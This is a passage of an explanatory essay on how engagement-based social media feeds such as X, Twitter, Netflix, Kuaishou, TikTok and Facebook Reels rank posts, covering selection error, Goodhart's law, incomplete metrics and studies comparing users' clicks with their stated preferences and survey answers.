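A single reply weight also treats congratulations and abuse alike. X had this problem in 2026. In July its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a boost for posts by "mutuals", people who follow each other. He said that the ranking had lacked this data and that replies had come to feel like a battleground among strangers (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). In August he called the reply prediction the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", posts designed to make them angry, because angry replies led to more such posts (404 Media, 2026, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*).

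Bier described the remedy as a "15x boost", but in the blog post's reading of the code, X added 15 to the existing weight of 5. The new weight of 20 applies only to original posts by mutuals. Suppose a friend's post has a reply probability of 0.02 and a stranger's provocation has 0.06. At a weight of 5, replies add 0.10 to the friend's score and 0.30 to the stranger's. At a weight of 20, they add 0.40 to the friend's score, which moves the friend's post ahead. The provocation still gets 0.30, but it now competes with higher-scoring posts from mutuals for the same 35 places. Bier said the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data or definition. A reduction is plausible, but its size is unproven.

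### Adjusting the order afterwards

X's ranking model scores each post independently of the other candidates. This keeps scores stable and lets the software reuse them for a few minutes, but a later step has to account for properties of the whole list, such as variety.

The blog post describes several such adjustments. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. If one author has posts scoring 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, the last two fall to about 0.56 and 0.35, and someone else's post with a score of 0.6 takes second place. Posts from strangers keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. The software can also lift one little-seen post by a small account to around sixteenth place, so that X can learn how people respond to it. The last adjustment weighs a post's score against its similarity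 to other posts, so that near-copies don't fill the feed. The advertising software may then move ordinary posts again to keep advertisements beside suitable content.

These rules are value choices too, and they can affect a post's rank more than the formula does. For example, a post from an account the user doesn't follow needs a score a third higher to rank equally with an original post from a followed account, which a critic reading only the weights would miss.

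### Why the highest score is usually too high

Even with well-chosen weights, sorting by a score tends to rank items too high when their scores overestimate their value. The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simple case where 1,000 candidates have true values drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and each score is the true value plus an independent error from the same distribution.

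The best of the 1,000 items has an expected true value of about 3.2. Adding the error makes the scores √2 (about 1.41) times as spread out as the values, so the expected top score is about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to that spread, so on average half of any score is value and half is error. The top-scored item therefore has an expected true value of about 2.3, which is half its expected score and lower than the 3.2 expected for the best item.

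| Candidates | Expected value of the best item | Expected value of the top-scored item |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

With errors of this kind, both the shortfall and the value of the chosen item grow with the number of candidates, so a larger search still helps, but less than the scores suggest. The errors do a little less harm in a feed of 35 posts than in a single slot. The top 35 by score have an average value of about 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the 35 most valuable posts. Halving the standard deviation of the errors would raise the value of the top-scored item from 2.3 to 2.9. Dividing every score by two would make the scores accurate but wouldn't change the order of the posts or the resulting feed.

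Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve, can lower the value of the top-ranked item. Clickbait might produce such errors in a metric based on clicks. Suppose ten of the 1,000 candidates are clickbait and each has an extra 10 points of error. One of those ten will almost certainly rank first, so the ranking in effect selects from ten items instead of 1,000, and the expected value of the top item drops to 1.1.

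In that example, all inflated errors are the same size. If the errors instead follow a Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve, half of them still lie between −1 and 1, but the largest of 1,000 is typically in the hundreds. The top item then ranks first almost entirely because of error. Its expected true value is below 0.01, hardly better than picking at random, and falls further as the number of candidates grows.

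Whether real feeds are like this depends on the tails of both the values and the errors. If a few songs are worth far more to a listener than the rest, and the errors are modest, picking the song with the top score is the right policy. A team can check which case applies by having people rate items from every band of scores, including the highest. Ratings keep rising with the score when the errors follow a bell curve. If ratings level off or fall in the highest band, the ranking is selecting for error there. Facebook's internal finding about the posts with the widest reach may be an example.

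### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which a metric can fail once people use it as a target. Distinguishing them is useful because a remedy for one may not fix another.

Regressional Goodhart is the selection error calculated above. The metric equals the value plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for high noise. A video app that promotes the clip with the longest predicted viewing time will often promote one whose viewing time it overestimated. More data and better models reduce this error.

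In the extremal form, the metric tracks the value over the ordinary range but not outside it. Among people who watch for between ten minutes and an hour, more viewing may well mean a better evening. The app's recommendations then start to produce five-hour evenings, which were almost absent from its data, and these viewers are short of sleep. The measurements may be accurate, but the team has extended the pattern beyond the evidence. It needs to ask those viewers separately about their evenings, or stop rewarding minutes beyond the range it has checked.

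Causal Goodhart arises when a metric and a value are correlated but raising the metric doesn't raise the value. Close friends, for example, comment on each other's posts because they are close. A feed that gets more comments by showing people strangers' arguments won't make anyone closer, however strong the original correlation was. To detect this, the team has to run an experiment that raises the metric for a random group of users and check whether the value rises too.

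Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. If replies raise a post's score, some authors will demand replies in their posts. According to Mick, X has responded by labelling such posts, and X describes the label as stopping predicted replies from counting towards the ranking. Mick couldn't confirm that this was in force because the final switch isn't in the public code. Better prediction may make adversarial Goodhart worse, since a model that correctly forecasts many replies to a manipulative post will rank it higher.

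One metric can fail in several of these ways at once. Ragebait scores well partly because a reply is poor evidence of value, partly because the feed provokes the replies, and partly because some authors write posts to get them.

### What happens to values the metric leaves out

Goodhart's law concerns a metric that tracks its value badly, but a metric can also track one value well and leave out others entirely. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves what happens in this second case in a simplified world.

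The world has several attributes, and a person wants more of each. Because the attributes share limited resources, more of one requires less of another past some point. The person gives a machine a metric that rewards only some of the attributes, and the machine changes the world step by step to maximize that metric. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because the machine can trade any remaining amount for more of something the metric rewards.

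The gains from this may still exceed the losses. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimising any incomplete metric eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off if, and only if, running one attribute down to its limit does harm that no achievable amount of the others could make up for.

Their running example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and users' limited attention caps the sum of their squares. Suppose the cap is 100 and the feed starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total utility of 16. The metric includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the machine shifts attention towards them, all four attributes reach 5 and utility rises to 20, the highest possible. The machine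 keeps shifting attention because doing so still raises its metric, and it ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality, no diversity or well-being, and a utility of 14.1.

Early in this process, the metric and the person's utility rise together, so a team that checked the metric only then would correctly judge it excellent. Later, the same metric leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

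Real feeds break several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem needs a fixed limit that forces trade-offs, but a poor feed may have room to improve everything at once. When YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, watch time eventually rose above its old level. The theorem also lets the machine freely sacrifice attributes that the metric omits, but a feed that made its users miserable enough would lose some of them and the revenue they bring. This protects users only partially, because people may stay on a platform they wish didn't exist, as the experiment with American students suggested. A ranking also can't push these trade-offs indefinitely, because it can only choose among posts that someone has written.

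The theorem also assumes that people want more of every rewarded attribute, but they don't always want more minutes or more replies. A real metric can therefore do harm through what it includes as well as what it omits. Designers can use the theorem to ask what a metric leaves out and what would stop the ranking from sacrificing it, but the theorem doesn't predict what will happen in any particular feed.

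### Whether limits contain the damage

Engineers can reasonably reply that serious platforms combine several objectives, set limits on harm, and stop or change course when something goes wrong, rather than maximising one number without restraint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell support part of this reply. In their model, the person does better if the machine leaves unchanged the attributes that the metric omits, or if she can keep revising the metric as the world changes.

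Adding objectives to a score helps less when their errors are correlated. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates with bell-curve errors, averaging two measures with independent errors raises the expected value of the top item from 2.3 to about 2.6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it rises only to about 2.35. Clicks, minutes and replies probably share many errors, because a compulsive user produces more of all three. A formula with sixty predictions may therefore contain far fewer than sixty separate pieces of evidence about value.

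A constraint protects only the attributes it covers. In the four-attribute example, suppose the team requires well-being to stay at 5 or above. The machine then raises revenue and engagement quality to about 6.1 each and still drives diversity to zero. The total is 17.2, better than 14.1 but short of 20. Adding a floor of 5 for diversity would bring the total to 20, but to set both floors the team would already need to know every attribute and the right level for each. And if the team can measure well-being only through a proxy, the ranking may keep the proxy above the floor while well-being falls.

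Limited optimisation means choosing a good item instead of the one with the highest score. One version picks at random from the top 10% of candidates.

| Errors in the score | Expected value of the top-scored item | Expected value of a random pick from the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Cauchy (heavy-tailed) | below 0.01 | about 0.3 |

The random pick loses nearly half the value when errors are well behaved but recovers some of it when they are not. To decide sensibly whether to use the random pick, a team needs to know what its errors are like at the top of the ranking.

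The reply therefore holds when the team can measure what it wants to protect, when its measures fail in different ways, and when someone checks results often enough to stop in time. The team can test each condition. It can withhold the top-ranked posts from a random share of users, show them the next-best candidates instead, and ask both groups about the values the formula leaves out. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's code already contains a mechanism that could withhold a fixed random share of pairings between posts and viewers, but the share is set to zero by default.

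## Judging what engagement says about value

A ranked feed produces clicks, minutes and replies, and the platform has to decide what they are evidence of. The usual inference runs in three lines:

1. The user engaged with the item.
2. People engage with what they prefer, so she preferred it.
3. What people prefer is good for them, so the item was good for her.

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. A recommender acts on a person's revealed preferences by showing them more items like those they engaged with.

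The inference is appealing partly because "prefer" has two meanings. If "she preferred it" means only that she picked it, line 2 is true by definition, but line 3 is doubtful because people pick things they regret. If it means that she judged the item better than the alternatives, line 3 is more plausible, but a click no longer establishes line 2. Goodrow's claim that YouTube viewers who watch for longer are "by definition" happier relied on both meanings.

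Several ordinary causes of engagement break the link between picking an item and judging it better.

| Cause | What the engagement may mean | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Position or default | The item was at the top, or played automatically | Shuffle the order or turn off autoplay for a random group |
| Lack of alternatives | It was the best of a poor selection | Show a random group a wider selection |
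| Curiosity | She wanted to find out what it was | Ask afterwards whether she wants more like it |
| Anger | She replied in order to object | Have people read a sample of replies |
| Impulse | She had meant to stop and didn't | Ask the next day how she feels about the session |

Exposure alone has a large effect on what people watch. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Netflix viewing data that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that he watches it.

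Line 3 can also fail when a user has plenty of choice and thinks carefully. Someone who calmly picks a video about a useless diet prefers it in both senses, but it may still harm her.

### Longer sessions, less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that users can regret their screen time even on a platform that aims only to make them happy. In the paper's model, the platform observes how long users stay but not how much they benefit. The regret can therefore arise without the motive commonly blamed for it, which is putting profit before users.

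The model divides each user into two selves. An impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and a deliberate self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. The researchers treat the deliberate self's preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what she could do with the same time elsewhere.
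- *q* is the probability, after each item, that she is still interested.
- *p* is the probability that an item triggers an impulse to see the next one. The researchers call this "moreishness", as with potato chips.

The session has two phases. While the deliberate self is interested, the user gains *v* − *W* per item, and this phase lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then she has had enough, but she can't leave until an item fails to trigger the impulse. She sees another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, gets nothing from them and loses *W* on each. Adding the phases gives:

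utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the utility would be negative, the deliberate self foresees this and she stays away. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content steadily more moreish, with *v* fixed at 1.5, *W* at 1 and *q* at 0.9.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Expected items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
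| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

Engagement rises by 40% between the first row and the third while utility falls by 80%. Someone comparing session lengths in an experiment would see an improvement at every step until the user deleted the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility.

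The platform could also have reached 14 items by holding *p* at zero and raising *q* to about 0.93, which means offering content that stays interesting for longer. Utility would then be 7 instead of 1. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to tell whether utility is 7 or 1.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping content may also be better. If *v* rises by 0.4 times *p* and the other numbers stay the same, utility rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9 and the session is nearly 19 items long. As with the incomplete metric in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, an early check wouldn't reveal the later decline. The model also implies that a feature such as autoplay can't be judged apart from the content it plays. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a feature to a host who keeps refilling a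 bowl, which is kind if the bowl holds salad and less so if it holds chips.

Two assumptions matter a good deal. The first is that the user knows on average how her visits will go, so she never uses an app that leaves her worse off on average. A real user may keep wrongly expecting to stop after ten minutes. The second is that her deliberate self is always right about what is good for her. This is reasonable for someone who scrolls until three in the morning, but less so for someone who disapproves of every comedy she enjoys.

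### Good choices from a poor selection

Engagement can miss value even when users have perfect self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a user who sees two items on each visit and takes the one she prefers, or neither. Her choice always reveals her preference, but only among the options on the screen.

Each item is either popular or niche. A popular item is worth 1 to everyone, apart from some random variation. A niche item is worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few. In the model, a niche item's average value across all users is zero, so if 1% of users love it, it is worth 99 to each of them.

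If the platform always shows two popular items, users pick something on about 84% of visits. When niche fans are rare enough, no other policy gets more engagement. Showing a fan her niche could raise her engagement rate only from 84% to nearly 100%, but it would raise her utility per visit from about 1.9 to 99. The gains differ so much because engagement counts every choice equally, however much the user likes the item.

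Besbes and colleagues propose showing each user one popular item and one niche item at first, then switching to two popular items if the user's choices suggest they aren't a fan of the niche one. For most users the trial ends after about one visit. If the platform values each visit at 99% of the one before, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4%. If the platform values only the present visit, engagement falls by 10.6% and average utility rises by 29.3%.

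The 53.4% figure describes a limiting case in which fans become ever rarer and each one's gain becomes ever larger, so nearly all of the improvement goes to a tiny group and the typical user gains nothing. In simulations with other distributions of taste, engagement and utility conflicted only when enough users disliked the niche. The size of the loss on a real platform depends on how many people have a strong interest in something the feed has never shown them.

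A team has to know why engagement is misleading before it tries to correct for it, because the two models call for different corrections. In Besbes and colleagues' model, the platform can try offering users something worth choosing and then trust their choices, so it never has to measure utility. The same trial would backfire with the impulsive users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, because their choices would show the platform which items they find hardest to resist.

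### Anger on Twitter

Comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one shows what the algorithm adds to a user's own choice of accounts, but not whether she wanted it. For example, she may follow a politician and hope to see only his angriest posts. To find out what users wanted, Milli and colleagues asked their 806 Twitter users about individual tweets.

In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each participant, while hiding them from view. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed, then showed the participant both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, participants rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They also judged each political tweet's slant, its hostility and its effect on how they felt about each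 political side.

The published 2025 version of the study gives these differences between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
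| Animosity towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Readers reported more of every emotion in the survey, including sadness and anxiety, after seeing the algorithm's tweets. The researchers had predicted that the tweets would make people happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings for retention and people presumably return to what cheers them up.

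The last two rows of the table test line 2 of the inference, because Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement. Line 2 looks wrong for political tweets and holds only weakly for tweets in general.

The researchers also used the answers to build a third timeline for each person, from the ten or so tweets that he or she most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's timeline, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, apparently because people objected to insults mainly when their own side was the target. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this side effect, though with only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, there may have been few civil ones from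 the other side.

Reader ratings could be biased, but GPT-4, a language model, gave similar results when it rated the tweets. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. Each rated about twenty tweets in a row, which is more deliberate than scrolling and may have tired them. The study measured reactions at one moment, so it can't show whether any of the feelings lasted.

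### Replies and values on X

Milli and colleagues asked about particular tweets, while Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked about people's values in general. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, they surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, using a psychological scale of 19 basic values, including caring, tradition and security.

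A browser extension collected each participant's algorithmic "For You" feed and the posts available from accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how much expressing each value changed the chance that a followed account's post would be promoted into the For You feed. Expressing security, tradition or conformity to rules raised that chance most, and expressing care for others lowered it most.

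Finally, they compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in the feed. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and −1 the reverse. The posts available from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with people's values, with no difference between the parties. For the values that the algorithm amplified, the correlation was −0.15. The study broke this down by party and by what participants did in the following 24 hours:

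| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values in posts they reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did. The researchers suggest that Democrats in particular reply to posts they object to, and that X treats those replies as a sign of interest and shows these users more such posts. X's value formula weighted replies heavily at the time, so even rare replies could have had a large effect.

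This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The researchers had value labels for 961 acts of engagement by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies across both parties. The study is also observational, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Epstein told 404 Media that the gap between the parties might come from the amount of right-wing content on X or from differences in how people react to opponents, and he declined to choose between them.

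The measure of alignment is also limited, because a person who cares deeply about nature may not want a feed full of posts about it and may have good reasons to read about security. A negative correlation means the feed's emphasis differs from the user's priorities, which is weaker evidence of a bad feed than her saying she didn't want the posts. Participants themselves thought the algorithm amplified values slightly in line with their own.

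The paper's figures show that people mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. Stanford University's news release about the study, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the figures don't support that for engagement in general.

### Toxic posts and unreliable news

When engagement falls after a kind of content is removed, that seems to show that people wanted it. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks, and engagement fell.

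One of the researchers describes the experiment in an article for ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago. It involved 742 people in the summer of 2022. A browser extension hid any text that an algorithm predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The mix of topics stayed almost the same, so the extension wasn't simply removing politics or sport.

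An index of engagement across the three sites fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations, and time on Facebook fell by about 9%. Participants spent some of the saved time on other platforms, such as Reddit. Their own posts were also less toxic, although the extension never hid anything they wrote.

A second experiment, a survey of 4,120 people, casts doubt on the usual inference that these users had lost something they valued. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments, which the researchers attribute to curiosity. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid for a later task reading similar posts. Some toxic posts made the task less attractive, but the overall results were mixed. So the extra clicks were not good evidence that toxicity benefited readers, though the experiment doesn't establish that all of it harmed them. A moderation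 team that sees engagement fall knows what the company lost, but still has to find out how the change affected users.

People can also engage with news they don't trust. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) describes a study in which young American adults had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds, according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. The 20 people in the final sample engaged about equally with reliable and unreliable sources, but gave significantly more coins to the reliable ones. One participant recalled that liking a single conspiracy post had brought many more.

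The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't have one. They also defined the gap broadly, counting any participant who engaged with low-quality news and then gave that category one coin or none. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to only 1.25 each, so someone with no strong views could easily have qualified.

In interviews, the same 20 people arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for an invented character, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. They were also about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, unlike the timelines that Milli and colleagues built from people's own wishes. What a good feed contains is a different question from what someone wants to see. People may be more open-minded when they choose for someone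 else, or the balanced set of 15 posts may have made variety easy.

### The case for trusting engagement

Engagement contains a lot of information about taste, and feeds that ignore it can be worse for users. The clearest evidence of how much it contains is the Netflix study, in which Zielnicki and colleagues modelled the choices of about two million American users among roughly 7,000 titles. They then estimated how much less people would watch if Netflix used a simpler recommender.

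| Replacement recommender | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, a personalised method Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Titles picked at random | −16% |

Engagement here is the chance that a user watches something on a given day. The falls in engagement are a model's estimates, not measurements from switching the recommender off, but the model did well in a separate experiment with about a million users in each of eight groups. When Netflix changed which kinds of titles it promoted, the predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

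In the same study, people to whom Netflix recommended a title were far more likely to watch it than average users who didn't get the recommendation. Existing taste accounted for 51.3% of that difference. Another 41.9% came from targeting, because recommendations had more effect on the people Netflix chose to show them to. The boost that a recommendation would give any user accounted for only 6.8%. Watching a recommended title on Netflix is therefore mostly a sign of interest in it, even though a recommendation triples an average user's chance of watching.

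The researchers argue that better retention should reflect greater benefit to users. Although several of them work for Netflix and own shares in it, they decline to make precise claims about that benefit because their model doesn't establish why a recommendation changes a choice. Saving someone a long search and tempting her into another episode would both count as engagement.

Evidence from shopping is somewhat closer to welfare. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues on personalised product rankings. Compared with showing everyone the bestsellers, personalisation produced substantial but uneven gains in consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to buyers and what they pay. Economists usually estimate this from choices, so the result assumes line 2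 of the inference and can't prove it. But the assumption is safer in a shop than in a feed, because people think more about paying for a sofa than about watching the next video, and they can often return a sofa that disappoints them.

In September 2026, Australia was considering a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said at the time that on a chronological feed engagement can fall by up to 50% and satisfaction drops sharply, because companies, brands and publishers crowd out everyone else. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replies that the law's supporters want people to spend less time on the platform, and that brands post so much because ranking rewarded them for it.

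That reply covers engagement but not satisfaction. If users say they are less happy with a chronological feed, the defence no longer depends on treating engagement as value. Milli and colleagues also found that users preferred the engagement-based feed overall over the chronological one, but by only 0.06 standard deviations, which is far smaller than a sharp drop. The platforms differ, and Instagram could settle much of the argument by publishing its satisfaction scores for users it randomly assigned to each feed.

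Defenders of engagement also have a fair objection to asking people what they want instead. Economists have long distrusted stated preferences because they may not predict what people do, and because people may give the answer they think a researcher wants. People can also describe who they would like to be. A reader who asks for foreign news and always skips it may be weak-willed, or she may never have wanted it much.

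*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment whose results partly support each side. The researchers first asked people how much they "actually" wanted to read various articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained models to predict both answers, then recommended an article to each of 6,488 new participants, either based on one of the two predictions or at random. All participants then read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it.

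The table below shows the results when the two predictions led to different articles. All rows except the first contain ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Result | "Actual" preference | "Ideal" preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

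People clicked more often on recommendations that matched what they actually wanted, and enjoyed them more, so the clicks reflected enjoyment. But they felt better off after the other kind of recommendation. A critic of engagement can cite that result, though a defender can answer that an article on personal finance may make people feel better off without changing what they do with their money. Both kinds of recommendation beat random ones on every measure, which suggests that following people's temptations is still better than ignoring their tastes.

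Both models in this experiment learned from survey answers, including the one that got more clicks. People could report what tempted them when asked. Surveys can therefore measure impulse as well as reflection, and a badly worded one could have the same faults as a click count.

To find evidence that is neither impulsive nor merely aspirational, a platform could let a random group of users choose each morning what kinds of items their feed will contain that evening, and hold them to the choice. They would choose away from temptation but have to live with the result. If they chose much the same mix as their clicks had produced, engagement would be a reasonable guide to what they want. If they chose a different mix and still preferred it after several weeks, their clicks had been misleading. If they kept choosing documentaries but asked for their old feed back within the week, their stated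 preference was probably aspirational.

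## Adding what users say to what they do

A platform can ask a few people about a few items and use their answers to adjust the ranking for everyone. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Pick a small random share of views.
2. Ask the viewer one question about the item.
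3. Give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom reply.
4. Train a model to predict the answer from behaviour and from features of the item.
5. Add the predicted answer to the value formula.
6. Keep collecting fresh answers and compare them with the predictions.

### From a few answers to a score for every video

Survey answers are very scarce. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe a system at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou that shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views. Users click on fewer than 2% of those questions. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer at most three or four times a year. The company can't learn what satisfies her from those answers alone, so it has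 to rely on answers from people who behave like her.

Kuaishou surveys viewers only after they have watched seven seconds or half of the video. Their answers are then based on some experience of the video, but the model gets no answers about videos that people reject immediately. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe a survey that Meta ran, which could appear after any recommended video, including one the user skipped.

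People who reply also differ from people who don't. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) at TikTok trained a second model to estimate each user's chance of replying, partly from how many surveys the user had answered before. They then weighted each answer by one divided by that chance. Suppose an app shows its survey to 1,000 keen users and 1,000 reluctant ones. Of the keen users, 100 reply and 80 of them are satisfied. Of the reluctant users, 20 reply and 10 are satisfied. The raw satisfaction rate is 90 out of 120, or 75%. If each reply from a keen user counts 10 times and each reply from a reluctant user counts 50 times, the rate becomes 1,300 out of 2,000, or 65%.

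The correction helped TikTok most in the quarter of cases where users were predicted to be least likely to reply. There, the chance that the model would score a disliked video as more likely to be disliked than another video rose from 71% to about 86%. But weighting works only if the reluctant users who reply resemble those who don't, because if they reply only when they are furious, each furious answer counts 50 times.

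Behavioural data is so much more plentiful than survey data that survey answers can end up having little or no effect on a model trained on both. Kuaishou therefore gives the survey its own small set of parameters, which behavioural data can't change. The system learns from pairs of videos, one satisfying and one not, and a further training rule pushes the main ranking model to put the satisfying one first. TikTok more simply adds each predicted survey answer to its value formula with its own weight.

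Bakhshi and colleagues change a video's score only when their model confidently predicts whether a user would say she is likely to return for more posts like it. The video gets a fixed boost if the predicted probability is above 0.76, and a penalty that grows as the probability falls below 0.38. The team set the upper threshold so that 80% of the boosts would be correct, but accepted as low as 60% for the penalties.

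Predictions of this kind are weak for any single person. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predicted answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates with bell-curve errors, the video with the highest prediction would get an answer only about 0.65 standard deviations above average. The correlation is low partly because people mis-tap or answer carelessly, and Yu and colleagues name random answers as an unsolved problem. A weak signal can still improve a feed on average when it covers billions of views.

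### Meta's interest survey on Facebook Reels

In January 2026 Meta described its User True Interest Survey model for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Meta asks users in randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. It collects thousands of answers a day, weights them for sampling and non-response, and converts each to a yes or a no. The survey model, which is small, predicts that yes or no mostly from predictions that the main ranking model already makes about behaviour.

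Meta compared the model with its previous rule for guessing interests. With the model, precision, the share of videos flagged as a match that users also called a match, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of users' matches that the software found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. These figures imply that users called about 39% of the videos a match.

| Per 1,000 rated videos | Previous rule | Survey model |
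|---|---|---|
| Matches found | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Videos wrongly flagged as matches | 191 | 151 |

The previous rule was very poor. Always answering "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rule. The survey model is clearly better, though more than a third of the videos it flags are still wrong according to users.

Meta put the prediction into the value formula, where it gives likely matches a modest boost and demotes likely mismatches. It also used the predictions to find candidates. It then ran an A/B test on more than 10 million people, giving randomly chosen users different versions of the product. The table shows the results alongside those from TikTok and from Kuaishou, which tested two parts of its app for seven days.

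| Platform | Change in survey answers | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Kuaishou | "Satisfied" +0.9% and +0.5%, "dissatisfied" −0.7% and −1.1% | Watch time +0.6% and +0.5% |
| TikTok | "Inappropriate" −2.06% | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% |

Violations of Facebook's content rules also fell, by 0.34%. The test is good evidence that people's answers contained information the old ranking lacked, and that using that information gave them more videos they found interesting.

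The ratings are much stronger evidence that the videos matched users' interests than that users were better off. Someone trying to give up gambling could truthfully say that a betting video matches her interests a great deal. The 5.2% rise in engagement doesn't help to interpret the ratings, because better videos and more compulsive ones can both lengthen a session. Meta also judged the model by retention, which it says improved, but it doesn't say by how much. The abstract of the underlying paper, in ACM RecSys' *Wednesday Poster Session*, describes the aim as making users feel "this app knows me!" and so keeping them for the long term. To learn whether the model served users, Meta could ask both groups the next day whether their time on Reels was well spent.

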